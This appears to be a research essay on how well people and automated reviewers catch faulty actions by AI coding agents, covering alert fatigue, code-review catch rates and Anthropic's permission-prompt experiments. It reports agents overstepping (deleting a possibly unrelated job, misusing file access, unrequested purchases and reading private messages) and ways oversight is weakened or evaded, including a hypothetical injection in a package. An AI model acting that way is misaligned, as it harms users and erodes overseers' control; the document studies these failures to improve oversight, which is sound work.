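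Permission prompts for agents resemble the unchanging version. The command differs each time, as the listed permissions did, but the layout and choices stay the same. Vance and colleagues describe an experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues (2013) that repeated a dialog box rapidly and then changed its contents. Only 14% of users noticed the change immediately. In a follow-up, showing the box more often cut the proportion who noticed to a third.

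Hospital doctors face similar prompts when they order drugs. Nanji, Seger and colleagues (2018), in *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients*, examined three years of alerts at a large teaching hospital. Clinicians overrode about 73% of the alerts for allergies, drug interactions and duplicate drugs. Across the alert types the researchers assessed, about 60% of overrides were appropriate, so clinicians overrode many alerts they should have heeded.

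It is harder to say how much of this was habituation. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, found that 112 primary-care clinicians were less likely to accept reminders when more of the reminders were repeats for the same patient. Simple habituation would also predict that acceptance of newly introduced reminders declines over time, but it did not. The clinicians may have been ignoring prompts that told them nothing new.

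### Trust

People also check a system less when they trust it. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews research on two forms of this problem. *Automation complacency* means monitoring an automated system too little and so missing its failures. *Automation bias* means relying on a system's advice instead of looking for evidence oneself. It can lead people to overlook a problem the system did not flag, or to follow advice that contradicts other information in front of them.

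A user who stops reading an agent's commands because the last fifty were fine may be complacent. Reading the agent's explanation of a command without ever looking at the command itself is a sign of automation bias.

Complacency appears mainly when people have other work to do. In one experiment, participants handled two flight tasks by hand while an automated system monitored the engines. They missed many more of the system's failures when its reliability was constant than when it varied. They had much less trouble detecting failures when watching the engines was their only job. People who delegate work to an agent so they can do something else are likewise dividing their attention, which puts them at greater risk of missing its errors.

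Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. They concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that instructions do not prevent automation bias. Training that exposes people to faulty advice is more promising. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) found that people trained this way checked later advice more thoroughly, although still not always enough.

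Trust in automation can also be too low. Some airports use automated explosives detectors to help screeners inspect cabin baggage. *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021), from the Swiss research centre CASRA, found that screeners' willingness to act on an alarm depends on how likely the bag is to contain a target. It recommends giving screeners clear instructions when fewer than half of the bags that set off an alarm contain explosives. Otherwise, a screener might reasonably conclude that the next alarm is probably false and ignore a correct one.

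### When it is reasonable not to check

Moray and Inagaki objected in 2000 that a missed failure does not prove complacency. Even an ideal monitor with several things to watch will sometimes be looking elsewhere when one of them fails. To call someone complacent, a researcher has to show that the person checked less often than the best strategy requires. Economists have a similar idea called *rational inattention*, in which people ration their attention by weighing the effort it takes against the benefit it brings. Temple University (2017) reported that Kirwan, one of the researchers on the warning experiments, likewise doesn't consider habituation necessarily bad, because the brain has no reason to devote its full resources to everything.

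Applied to a permission prompt, the argument is that a careful check is worthwhile only when

p × g × H > k

A careful check is worthwhile when it costs less than the expected harm it prevents, which is the probability that the action is dangerous, times the harm it would do, times the increase in the catch rate over a quick glance. Suppose a careful check costs $1 of the user's time and catches 80% of dangerous actions, while a quick glance catches 10%. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the check is worthwhile only when the possible harm exceeds about $1,400. If one in 100,000 is dangerous, the threshold is about $140,000. A user who checks a better agent less often may therefore be responding correctly, and a rising approval rate for agents' pull requests could reflect better code as well as complacency.

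But the possible harm varies widely between actions. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and a user receives 980 prompts for actions that could each do $100 of damage and 20 for actions that could each do $50,000. Checking all of them costs $1,000 and prevents about $770 of expected harm, so checking none would be better than checking all of them. Checking only the 20 with the larger possible harm costs $20 and prevents $700 of expected harm.

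The user can do this only if they can pick out the 20 before reading them carefully. If all the prompts look alike, it is reasonable to skim every one, even though a careful check of the right 20 would be worth 35 times its cost. Marking the high-stakes prompts makes it rational for the user to check those carefully.

The calculation also assumes that the user knows how often the agent proposes something dangerous. Fifty harmless actions in a row are weak evidence of this rate, because a user would see such a run 61% of the time if one action in 100 were dangerous, and 95% of the time if one in 1,000 were. Users may also miss harm that has already happened, which makes the agent's record look better than it is.

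The person who checks may not be the one who suffers the harm. If a user expects to bear 2% of a $50,000 loss, a check that costs them a dollar is worth only 70 cents to them. It is then rational for the user to skip the check, even though other people would bear most of the loss.

The rational-inattention reply is a good defence of users against the charge of carelessness, but a reviewer who skims for good reasons catches dangerous actions at the same rate as one who skims out of laziness. Having good reasons to skim therefore gives no extra protection to a deployer who relies on that reviewer as a safeguard.

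### Telling the causes apart

By the hundredth prompt of the day, a user may be tired, have seen no dangerous commands, know the prompt's layout by heart and have good reason to trust the agent. Researchers can't tell from a low catch rate alone which of these is responsible. They have to change one and hold the others steady, as Vance and colleagues did when they varied the look of the warnings but not the risks. Even then, different causes can produce similar results. Attention to repeated warnings partly recovers overnight, so a user who does better the next morning may have been tired the day before or may have habituated to the prompts.

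| Cause | Signature in the data | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Time on task | The catch rate falls within a session, especially at a fast pace, and recovers after a break | Breaks, shorter sessions, a slower pace |
| Rarity | Misses are high even in short sessions, with few false alarms and quick decisions that nothing is wrong; detection improves when bad items become more common | Bursts of known bad items with feedback, at the cost of more false alarms |
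| Repetition | Responses weaken as similar prompts accumulate, even when many are serious; people look at less of each prompt; a new appearance restores some attention | Fewer prompts, with an appearance that changes |
| Trust | Checking declines as the system builds a good record, especially when the person has other work; people accept the system's mistakes | Experience of failures in training; marking high-stakes actions so that people know where to look |

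## What code reviewers catch, and how volume changes it

A code reviewer may be looking for anything from a wrong comparison sign to a missing security check, whereas airport screeners and radiologists know roughly what a threat or a tumour looks like. Since the 1970s, researchers have been measuring how many faults code reviewers find. Even careful reviewers miss a large share, and they tend to find fewer faults per line when they read faster or have more to read.

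### Careful inspection

The most thorough kind of code review is the formal inspection. *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes how it was done at IBM. About four people took part, including the designer, the programmer and a tester. Each studied the material alone. Then one of them talked the others through every piece of logic and every branch at least once, while the group looked for errors. They did not discuss fixes. A moderator, usually from an unrelated project, recorded each error and later checked that somebody had corrected it.

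Fagan measured the success of inspections by their catch rate, the share of known errors they found. At the insurance company Aetna, two programmers wrote a program of 4,439 statements, and three to five people inspected its design and then its code. The inspections found 38 errors per 1,000 statements. Testing found another 8 per 1,000, and nobody found any more in six months of use, so the catch rate was 82%. In a systems-programming project, inspections found about two thirds of the errors reported during development.

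Both figures probably overstate what a single review would catch. They combine an inspection of the design with an inspection of the code, and each alone found less. They also leave out any error that nobody had found by the time Fagan counted.

Reviewing code this carefully takes a lot of time. For systems code, Fagan suggested a rate of about 125 lines an hour for each person's preparation and about 150 for the meeting. At those rates, four people would spend almost 59 person-hours on 1,000 lines before fixing any errors. Fagan also observed that most teams found fewer errors after two hours and recovered after doing something else, so he advised no more than two sessions of two hours each per day. That limits a team to about 600 lines of systems code a day. The Aetna team worked four to six times faster, but on simpler code.

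Individual reviewers seem to catch somewhat less. In *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, Kemerer and Paulk (2009) analysed two sets of 371 and 246 programs by developers who reviewed their own work. At the recommended speed of 200 lines an hour or less, the developers found more than half of the defects in their code and nearly two thirds of those in their designs. Review speed made a significant difference even after the researchers allowed for each developer's ability. Causation may partly run the other way, because stopping to deal with defects slows a review down.

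Reviewers may work faster than recommended. Paulk (2005), in *An Empirical Study of Process Discipline and Software Quality*, warned that an organisation may review code consistently but too fast for the reviews to be effective. A record that someone approved every change is therefore weak evidence of how many faults they caught. Paulk also found that years of experience, a common stand-in for ability, had no significant effect on software quality.

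### Faults that attention alone does not find

The ideal reviewer has full attention and enough time, but may still not be looking for the right thing. In *Less is More* (2022), developers reviewed code with two security vulnerabilities. Of those given no security instructions, 3% found the first vulnerability and 21% found the second, an outdated algorithm for protecting passwords. Of the 117 developers told to focus on security, about 46% found the first and about 62% found the second.

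Telling reviewers what kind of fault to look for therefore appears to help a great deal. But the catch rates don't show how much of the gain came from better judgement, because people who expect a vulnerability may also be more willing to report one.

*Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021) gives some idea of how often reviewers miss a vulnerability because they aren't looking for one, rather than because they don't know how to recognize it. Its 146 participants reviewed code that failed to check its input properly, and 45% found the vulnerability. Another 14% found it on a second look, after the researchers warned participants that the code contained one. The other 41% never found it, so the warning and second look together corrected only about a quarter of the original misses.

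The type of vulnerability made a large difference to whether participants found it. Some participants had code open to SQL injection, a well-known attack in which someone types database commands into an input field. Others had code that failed to validate a quantity, a flaw with no similarly familiar attack. Of the participants who never found their vulnerability, 91% had the quantity version.

Hiring experienced reviewers does not reliably solve this. Researchers paid 30 developers to search a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities, and none found all seven. *Towards Evidence-Based Assessment of Factors*, a Berkeley doctoral dissertation, describes the developers' overall effectiveness as low. Their effectiveness varied widely, and neither experience nor education predicted it. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. Some of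 the variation may therefore reflect how readily they called something a vulnerability, as with reviewers A and B in the earlier example.

An ideal-reviewer baseline therefore has to specify what the reviewer knows and is looking for. Someone who reads an agent's pull request to check that a new feature works could study every line and still miss a security hole.

### Larger changes

The best-known advice on how much code to review at once comes from SmartBear, a company that sells review software. Over ten months, 50 developers at Cisco used its tool to review every change to a conferencing product, producing data on 2,500 reviews and 3.2 million lines of code. In a 2006 article for CM Crossroads, SmartBear advised reviewing no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time, no faster than 300 to 500 lines an hour, and for no longer than 60 to 90 minutes.

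The size and speed limits are based on *defect density*, the number of defects reviewers find per 1,000 lines. SmartBear treats density as a measure of how effective a review is, but it isn't a catch rate, because nobody knew how many defects the code contained. The one-hour limit comes partly from the other two limits, since reviewing the maximum of 400 lines at the maximum speed of 400 lines an hour takes one hour.

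Conley's *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever* is a sceptical reading of the full study. SmartBear's analysts didn't fully trust the defect records in their database, so they counted defects by reading the discussions in a random sample of 300 reviews. Reviewers had found no defects in 61% of these. The analysts also reported that reviewers found defects at a fairly steady rate per hour, however large the change.

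If reviewers found defects at a steady hourly rate, that alone would make the number they find per 1,000 lines fall as they read faster. A reviewer who finds 15 defects an hour finds 50 per 1,000 lines when reading 300 lines an hour, but only 15 per 1,000 when reading 1,000 lines an hour. The faster reviewer finds as many defects per hour but leaves more behind in the code. If this explanation is right, large changes are a problem mainly because reviewers don't spend proportionally more time on them.

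A low defect density is also ambiguous. In about 15% of the Cisco reviews, the author had annotated the code to explain the changes, and reviewers found hardly any defects in this code. SmartBear read 300 of these reviews, found reviewers arguing with the notes and examining other parts of the code, and concluded that the authors had caught their own mistakes while writing the notes. Conley thought it more likely that the explanations had made reviewers less critical. SmartBear's reading is evidence that the reviewers were paying attention, but it doesn't establish how many defects they missed. The same doubt applies to reviews of changes that an agent has explained itself.

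### Later files

Most review tools list the changed files in alphabetical order, and reviewers tend to start at the top. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) tested whether a file's position affects which bugs reviewers find. The researchers asked 106 participants, most of them software developers, to review a change to five files of 44 to 63 lines each. They planted one bug in the first file and an unrelated bug in the last, and swapped the two files for about half of the participants. They renamed the files so that the order still looked alphabetical.

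One bug was a condition that left out a case described in the documentation. It was found by 34 of the 56 participants (61%) who saw it in the first file, but only 18 of the 50 (36%) who saw it in the last. The other bug was a missing "break" statement, which made the program run instructions it should have skipped. Participants found it 52% of the time in the first file and 43% in the last, a difference that could easily be chance.

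Position had a large effect on whether participants found one bug and an uncertain effect on whether they found the other. Participants kept the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. The whole change was only about 250 lines, well within SmartBear's limits, and 30 of the 106 participants found neither bug. Most participants thought position had made no difference to them, which is a reason not to rely on reviewers' own accounts of how evenly they read.

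Fregnan and colleagues also examined 219,476 pull requests from 138 popular Java projects. Files that came later in a pull request received fewer comments, even after the researchers controlled for the number of changed lines, the number of people commenting and whether the file was a test.

The effect on software quality looks smaller. In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) tracked files from 330,343 pull requests in 182 projects and found that 56.7% of files in first position later needed bug fixes, compared with 61.5% of those in thirtieth position. Later bug fixes are a loose measure of what reviewers missed, since more than half of all the files had one. The files were also ordered alphabetically rather than at random, so the roughly five-point difference could come from the kinds of file that appear late in the list.

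Rahman and colleagues found clearer evidence that reviewers pay less attention to each file in a large change. Each additional file in a pull request cut the odds that a given file would receive a comment by about 8.7%. If the effect compounds, ten more files would cut those odds by about 60%. But the files that received comments were no less likely to need a bug fix later, perhaps because reviewers comment most on complicated code. Pull requests with around ten files had the lowest rate of later bugs. The researchers suggest that a very small change may not give reviewers enough context. Splitting an agent's work into the smallest possible pieces may therefore not be the best way to help reviewers.

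### Four hundred reviewers of agents' code

These experiments capture one review at a time. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied how people's reviews change as they see more pull requests from AI agents. They used a dataset of pull requests that agents such as GitHub Copilot and Devin submitted to open-source projects in the first seven months of 2025. They selected the 400 people who had reviewed at least ten of these pull requests, and who had written 11,429 reviews in total. They then divided each person's reviews, in order, into tenths.

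| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Commented without deciding | 60.9% | 52.0% |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Approval rose by 14.5 percentage points, while inline comments, which reviewers attach to particular lines of code, fell by 22%. The table compares the two extremes. Approval rose less, from 30.1% to 36.8%, between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews. 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% less approving, and 20% stayed the same.

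The increase was clear only for Copilot, at 9.1 points between the halves. For Devin it was 3.8 points, with a confidence interval that included zero. Too few people had repeatedly reviewed the other agents' work to tell whether there was an increase.

To check whether reviewers had become more lenient towards everybody, Yu and colleagues collected 11,415 reviews of human-written pull requests from the same projects. In January 2025, reviewers approved 30.7% of agents' pull requests and 37.8% of people's. By June, approval of people's pull requests had fallen to 29.1%, and approval of agents' was about ten points higher. The gap was wider in July, but there were only 207 reviews of human-written pull requests that month.

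This is good evidence against general leniency. It is weaker evidence about why agents received more approvals, because better code from agents would produce the same pattern. Developers may also have started giving agents the easier tasks and keeping the harder ones, which could lower approval of human-written code even if people reviewed it just as strictly. The comparison also uses monthly averages and doesn't track individual reviewers. Of the 1,851 people who reviewed human-written code, 728 also reviewed agents' code, but only 26 reviewed enough of it in both the early and late months to compare the same person over time.

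The median time between an agent opening a pull request and a person submitting a review also rose, from 3.9 hours in the earlier half to 13.5 hours in the later half. This interval includes nights, meetings and time in a queue as well as reading time, so the increase does not show that reviewers took more care. Yu and colleagues think reviewers left the pull requests waiting longer and then spent less time inspecting them. The shorter comments make this plausible, but the researchers did not measure reading time.

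### Earned trust, backlog or habituation

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations and favour the last. Reviewers may have learned from experience that the agents' code was good, they may have approved more to clear a growing backlog, or they may have become habituated after many uneventful reviews.

The paper's main argument against earned trust as the explanation for rising approval rates is that reviewers also wrote fewer comments. If reviewers had only come to trust the agents, they should have approved more while inspecting the code as thoroughly as before. But the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most, with a correlation of −0.56.

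But reviewers mostly comment when they find something to comment on, so a reviewer who reads just as carefully will comment less and approve more often if the code contains fewer faults. We would therefore expect this correlation if the code had improved. A drop in effort wouldn't rule out earned trust either, because trust can be a good reason to inspect less, as the earlier calculation of when a check is worth doing showed.

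The main evidence for a backlog is the longer wait. If backlogs made reviewers approve more, slower reviews should have ended in approval more often, but the correlation between waiting time and approval was only 0.08 and not statistically significant. The median reviewer in the study reviewed only 17 pull requests from agents. Reviewers may have had plenty of other work, but 17 reviews over weeks or months is a much lower rate than 50 permission prompts in a day.

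Habituation is hard to identify from records like these. In their work on security warnings, Vance and colleagues varied one possible cause while holding the others steady. Nobody did that here, so we can't tell from the records whether a reviewer's attention has faded or the reviewer has decided that close reading isn't worth the time.

Yu and colleagues give two further reasons to doubt that better code explains the rise. The typical pull request did not get smaller, so reviewers weren't just seeing simpler changes. Approval also seemed to follow each reviewer's experience more closely than the date, but updates to the agents should have affected all reviewers at about the same time. In separate regressions for each of 343 reviewers, experience had a positive coefficient for 65% of them, and the date for 46%.

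However, the size of a pull request is a poor guide to its quality, and the regressions could not easily separate the effect of a reviewer's experience from that of the date. The two always increase together, and the data included only a couple of dozen reviews or fewer for most reviewers. The code itself could also improve with the reviewer's experience, because a reviewer who also gave the agent the task may have learned to write clearer instructions and to choose tasks that the agent does well.

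Yu and colleagues acknowledge the decisive limit of their study, which is that they had no direct measure of whether the agents' code improved. All four agents they compared received updates during 2025, and if the code got better, approving more of it was the right response.

Requests for changes may have fallen because fewer pull requests were faulty or because reviewers caught a smaller share of the faulty ones, and the review records fit either explanation. Suppose that reviewers request changes only when a pull request is faulty, and that they initially catch 80% of faulty pull requests. The initial request rate of 11.2% would then mean that 14% of pull requests were faulty. By the last tenth of reviews, the request rate had halved to 5.6%. The share of faulty pull requests could have halved to 7% while reviewers still caught 80% of them, or it could have stayed at 14% while the catch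 rate halved to 40%.

Telling these cases apart requires pull requests independently known to be good or bad. Without them, the study is strong evidence that people's reviews of agents' code changed within months, but only suggestive evidence that reviewers caught less. The change is still a problem for an actual-reviewer baseline, because a catch rate measured when a team first adopts an agent may not hold six months later.

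### More pull requests, and some that nobody reads

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI warned in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025) that agents quickly produce more code than people can thoroughly oversee. OpenAI reports that by October 2025 its automated code reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company. That figure counts only automated reviews, so it does not show how many of those pull requests a person also read, or how many each human reviewer received.

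The code still contained faults. The automated reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by OpenAI's Codex agent. Of those comments, 46% led the author to change the code, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests.

In the full dataset behind *Habituation at the Gate*, 2,494 people wrote 16,895 reviews of agents' pull requests, or about seven each. But the 400 repeat reviewers, 16% of the people, wrote 68% of the reviews, an average of 29 each. Everyone else averaged fewer than three. A company that measured its baseline by sampling reviewers at random could therefore end up testing mostly people who rarely review an agent's work. Sampling reviews at random instead would give more weight to the people the company actually relies on.

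These records also omit any pull request that a maintainer merged without reviewing it. A lack of comments doesn't show that a pull request went unreviewed, because a reviewer may read a change carefully and approve it without commenting. Even before coding agents were common, only 12% of the pull requests that Fregnan and colleagues collected had a review comment from a person.

When pull requests go unread, approval rates can look good while overall detection falls. If a team catches 60% of the faulty pull requests it reads but has time to read only half of all pull requests, it catches 30% of the faulty ones overall.

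## What people catch when they approve an agent's actions

Researchers who studied agents' pull requests could not tell whether reviewers were catching less, because nobody knew which pull requests were faulty. In an experiment on permission prompts reported in August 2026, Anthropic avoided this problem by planting a dangerous command in each session. About one in seven people refused it. This is probably the most direct measurement so far of the actual-reviewer baseline for permission prompts, although parts of the experiment's design make the figure hard to apply to ordinary use.

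### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study, which took place in an environment built for it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the experimenters changed the text of one permission prompt to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous could run, because only the text had changed.

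The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. The automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed flat.

The decline is steep, but it accounts for little of the gap between people and the automated reviewer. If every tester had done as well as those who saw the command early, the overall catch rate would have been about 17%, which would have closed three or four points of a 75-point gap. Most of the misses must therefore have a cause that was already present near the start of a session. Testers may not have expected anything dangerous, may have arrived with a habit of clicking "approve", or may not have cared what happened in a test environment.

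### What a person adds to the automated reviewer

Anthropic also compared the automated reviewer's decisions with the testers' decisions on each command. The automated reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused only 6 that it allowed.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
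| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If either reviewer could stop a command, the pair would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. Adding a person to the automated reviewer would have raised the catch rate by about half a percentage point, but it would have interrupted that person for every prompt.

The gain is small partly because testers missed so much, and partly because they tended to miss the same commands as the automated reviewer. If their misses had been unrelated, testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands that the automated reviewer allowed. They refused 6, a shortfall that chance would rarely produce if the commands were all different. But Anthropic does not report how many different commands it used. If it repeated a few of them many times, the shortfall could come from one or two that were hard for both testers and the automated reviewer to catch.

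The result also depends on whether the user can overrule the automated reviewer. Testers approved 800 of the 937 commands that the automated reviewer blocked. If it instead referred those commands to users, and users treated the referrals like any other prompt, the two together would stop only 137. Users might well look more carefully at a prompt that a model had already flagged, but this experiment did not test that.

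It also did not test what a careful person would add, because the six extra catches came from reviewers who let through 86% of clearly dangerous commands. Someone who reads every command and remembers what they asked for might catch quite different things from those the model catches.

### Which way the design leans

The most obvious objection is that the testers had nothing to lose, since the command could only damage a throwaway environment. Under the earlier rule for when a check is worth the effort, they had little reason to read it. Some may even have read and understood the command, then approved it because it couldn't damage anything that mattered. Their catch rate would then be lower than that of people working on their own projects.

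It is unclear how much lower, because people with a lot at stake don't seem to read prompts especially carefully. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. The 65 who worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving actions without close review more often than the others did, for six of the seven kinds of action in the survey. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. These are self-reports, and a survey can't show what would happen if the same developer moved to more dangerous work. But they don't support the idea that real stakes would have greatly changed the testers' results.

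The testers also didn't know the code. A developer in a familiar project would know which database is live and which folder holds the only copy of some data. That knowledge matters less when a command is plainly dangerous in any project, so unfamiliarity probably lowered the catch rate only a little.

Being evaluated could have made the testers more or less careful. People often take more care when they know someone is watching, but these testers thought they were in a coding study and may have focused on finishing the coding. It is also unclear how closely they resemble Claude Code's users, because Anthropic calls them "professional testers" in its text and "paid developers" in the caption to its chart.

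The choice of commands has the opposite effect, because real dangers are often harder to see than planted ones. In one incident from Anthropic's internal log, a user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched the cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, even though that job could have belonged to someone else. The user would see only an ordinary delete command in the approval prompt, which is what they had asked for.

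In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) examined 290 public reports of agents misusing access to files. They judged that the user's review, or lack of it, contributed to the misuse in 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had let the agent act without asking, in 31 the approval prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the action, and some reports fell into both groups. For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains. The reports are not a random sample, since people write about disasters more than near misses. But they suggest that a catch rate for obvious dangers is likely to overstate the rate for dangers in general.

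This applies to the automated reviewer too. The developer Simon Willison imagines a malicious software package with instructions for the agent to fetch some model files using a command that looks harmless but steals the user's data. He doubts that any version of the automated reviewer could prevent this attack.

Testing with a planted command may still favour the automated reviewer over the person. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined in March, the model had recognised the danger but mistaken something the user had said for permission. A command unrelated to anything the user said gives the model few chances to make that mistake. It also removes the person's main advantage, which is knowing what they meant. The experiment therefore tested whether each reviewer recognises a dangerous command, but hardly tested whether they can tell if the user wanted it, which is more difficult.

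#### Missing false alarms

Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for the testers, so nobody can calculate their sensitivity (d′) or response bias (c). A tester who refused 13.6% of all prompts at random would have had the same catch rate with no ability to tell dangerous commands from harmless ones. If the testers refused 3% of harmless prompts, which is how often Claude Code's users refuse permission prompts of all kinds, their d′ would be about 0.8 and their c about 1.5, indicating some ability to recognise danger and a very strong reluctance to refuse prompts. If they refused only 0.5% of harmless prompts, their d′ would be about 1.5.

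The automated reviewer's advantage is unlikely to come from blocking everything, since an earlier version stopped only 0.4% of ordinary actions in March.

#### Who reached the fiftieth prompt

Repetition may have caused the fall from 17% to 5%, but Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared. If it did not, the number of prompts a tester had already answered may have depended on the tester. Someone who clicks through prompts quickly will answer more of them in an hour, so the testers who had answered 50 or more may include many who would have missed the command at any point. The reported decline would then overstate the effect of repetition. If the more conscientious testers stayed longer, the reported decline would understate that effect.

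The later commands could also have been harder to recognise, although the automated reviewer's steady performance is evidence against this. The airport researchers dealt with such problems by randomly assigning screeners to longer or shorter sessions. Anthropic does not say how many testers were in each group. If 200 testers had each answered 50 prompts, a catch rate of 5% would be based on ten refusals.

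Because each tester saw only one dangerous command, we can't tell from the experiment whether everybody catches about one in seven, or whether one person in seven catches nearly all of them and everyone else catches none. If the second is true, a company could look for those people and give them the important reviews.

None of these problems seems large enough to reverse the ranking for obvious dangers, because ordinary users would have to catch more than six times the share that the testers did to match the automated reviewer. The size of the gap is much less certain. The experiment also doesn't show which reviewer is better for ambiguous commands in a project the user knows well.

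### Approval in ordinary use

Claude Code's usage data come from real work, but they don't show which commands were dangerous. In March, Anthropic reported that users approve 93% of permission prompts, and by August it reported 97%. If the two figures measure the same thing, the refusal rate fell from 7% to 3%. Users may have become less attentive, or the agent may have proposed fewer actions worth refusing. The study of pull requests had the same ambiguity. Users reject plans far more often, at 39%, but they may ask for a plan specifically when they expect to disagree.

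Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the program's command-line version had written a rule that allows some shell commands without a prompt. About 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules that allow everything run through a programming language such as Python. Anthropic regards these language rules as practically equivalent to allowing everything, because a Python program can delete files or send data anywhere. The share of users with an allow-rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks, and 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

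After many interruptions, a user may write a standing rule just to stop them, so the rule does not show that the user considers the commands safe. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which examines how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver.

Because of these rules, the testers' 13.6% could be too high for Claude Code as people actually used it. If dangerous commands were spread evenly over sessions, and users caught 13.6% of them in most sessions but none in the quarter that start with permission checks bypassed, they would catch about 10% overall. The broad allow-rules would reduce this further, because they let the commands that can do the most damage run without approval.

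Developers who review code carefully do not necessarily review their agents' actions carefully. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, about half of the developers said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these careful reviewers, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They were most likely to skip close review when agents wanted to reach the internet or connected tools, and least likely when agents wanted to read secrets. Even for secrets, 21% of all the developers often approved access without close review.

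People also stop agents without being prompted. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports on a study of millions of interactions in which experienced users approved actions automatically more often but also interrupted the agent more often. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when necessary. A catch rate for prompts leaves out these interventions, which can stop an agent that is slowly heading in the wrong direction but are less useful against a command that finishes in a second.

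Anthropic has made the automated reviewer the default, so many of the people who still approve each action by hand will have chosen to. They may read prompts more carefully than the users who approved 97% of them.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Catching a planted command is only useful as a sign that a reviewer prevents harm, so Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts whose owners had agreed to this. A model then graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a live database, and 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company.

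Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. The gap persisted at every severity level Anthropic tested.

This evidence comes from real users with real stakes, which the experiment lacked. But its percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and they can differ even when the two modes are equally harmful. Suppose each mode has the same number of sessions, and 63 in each contain serious unrequested harm. If the safety systems flag 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 automated ones, including all the harmful ones, the rates are 6.3% and 2.4%. This could happen if the systems flag sessions for blocked attempts, because more sessions with the automated reviewer would then be flagged for harm that never occurred. If the systems were instead less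 likely to flag sessions with the automated reviewer, its advantage would be larger than it looks.

Users also chose their own mode in those months, before the default changed. In March, Anthropic had advised against replacing careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure with the automated reviewer. Users who followed this advice would have kept manual approval for work on live systems, where severe harm is easiest to cause, and that would make manual approval look worse than it is. But the automated reviewer lets an agent work for longer without stopping, so each of those sessions probably contained more actions and more chances for something to go wrong. Counting harm per session is therefore unfair to the automated reviewer.

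A session with manual approval may also include many commands that nobody approved individually, because users' broad allow-rules still apply. The 6.3% then measures manual approval together with the exceptions users have made to it. This suits an actual-reviewer baseline, but it doesn't show that people reviewed the harmful actions and approved them.

The grading adds some uncertainty. A model had to decide what the user had explicitly asked for, and a click on "approve" may or may not have counted as asking. Anthropic does not report how many sessions it graded or how often people agreed with the grades. Anthropic could have settled the selection problems by switching the default for a random half of its users and comparing harm in all of their sessions. Still, the same reviewer did better in both the comparison and the experiment. Because the two have different weaknesses, the ranking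 is more credible than it would be from either alone, though the ratio of 6.3 to 2.4 is much less certain.

### When violations are frequent

People did far better in a smaller experiment the same month. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people with no software background to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The assistant took 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's goals, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass and reading the user's private messages.

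Some participants approved or refused each action themselves. Others had a model that let eight actions through and referred ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to them. The remaining participants began by writing rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They could allow each of these, forbid it or have the assistant ask.

| How participants gave permission | Participants | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Time spent, in seconds |
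|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 |
| Decided what a model referred to them | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 |
| Wrote rules beforehand | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 |

The people who reviewed every action spent about eight seconds on each. They blocked 59.6% of the overreach and 5.9% of the necessary actions (their false-alarm rate). This gives a d′ of about 1.8, so they could evidently tell the two apart fairly well.

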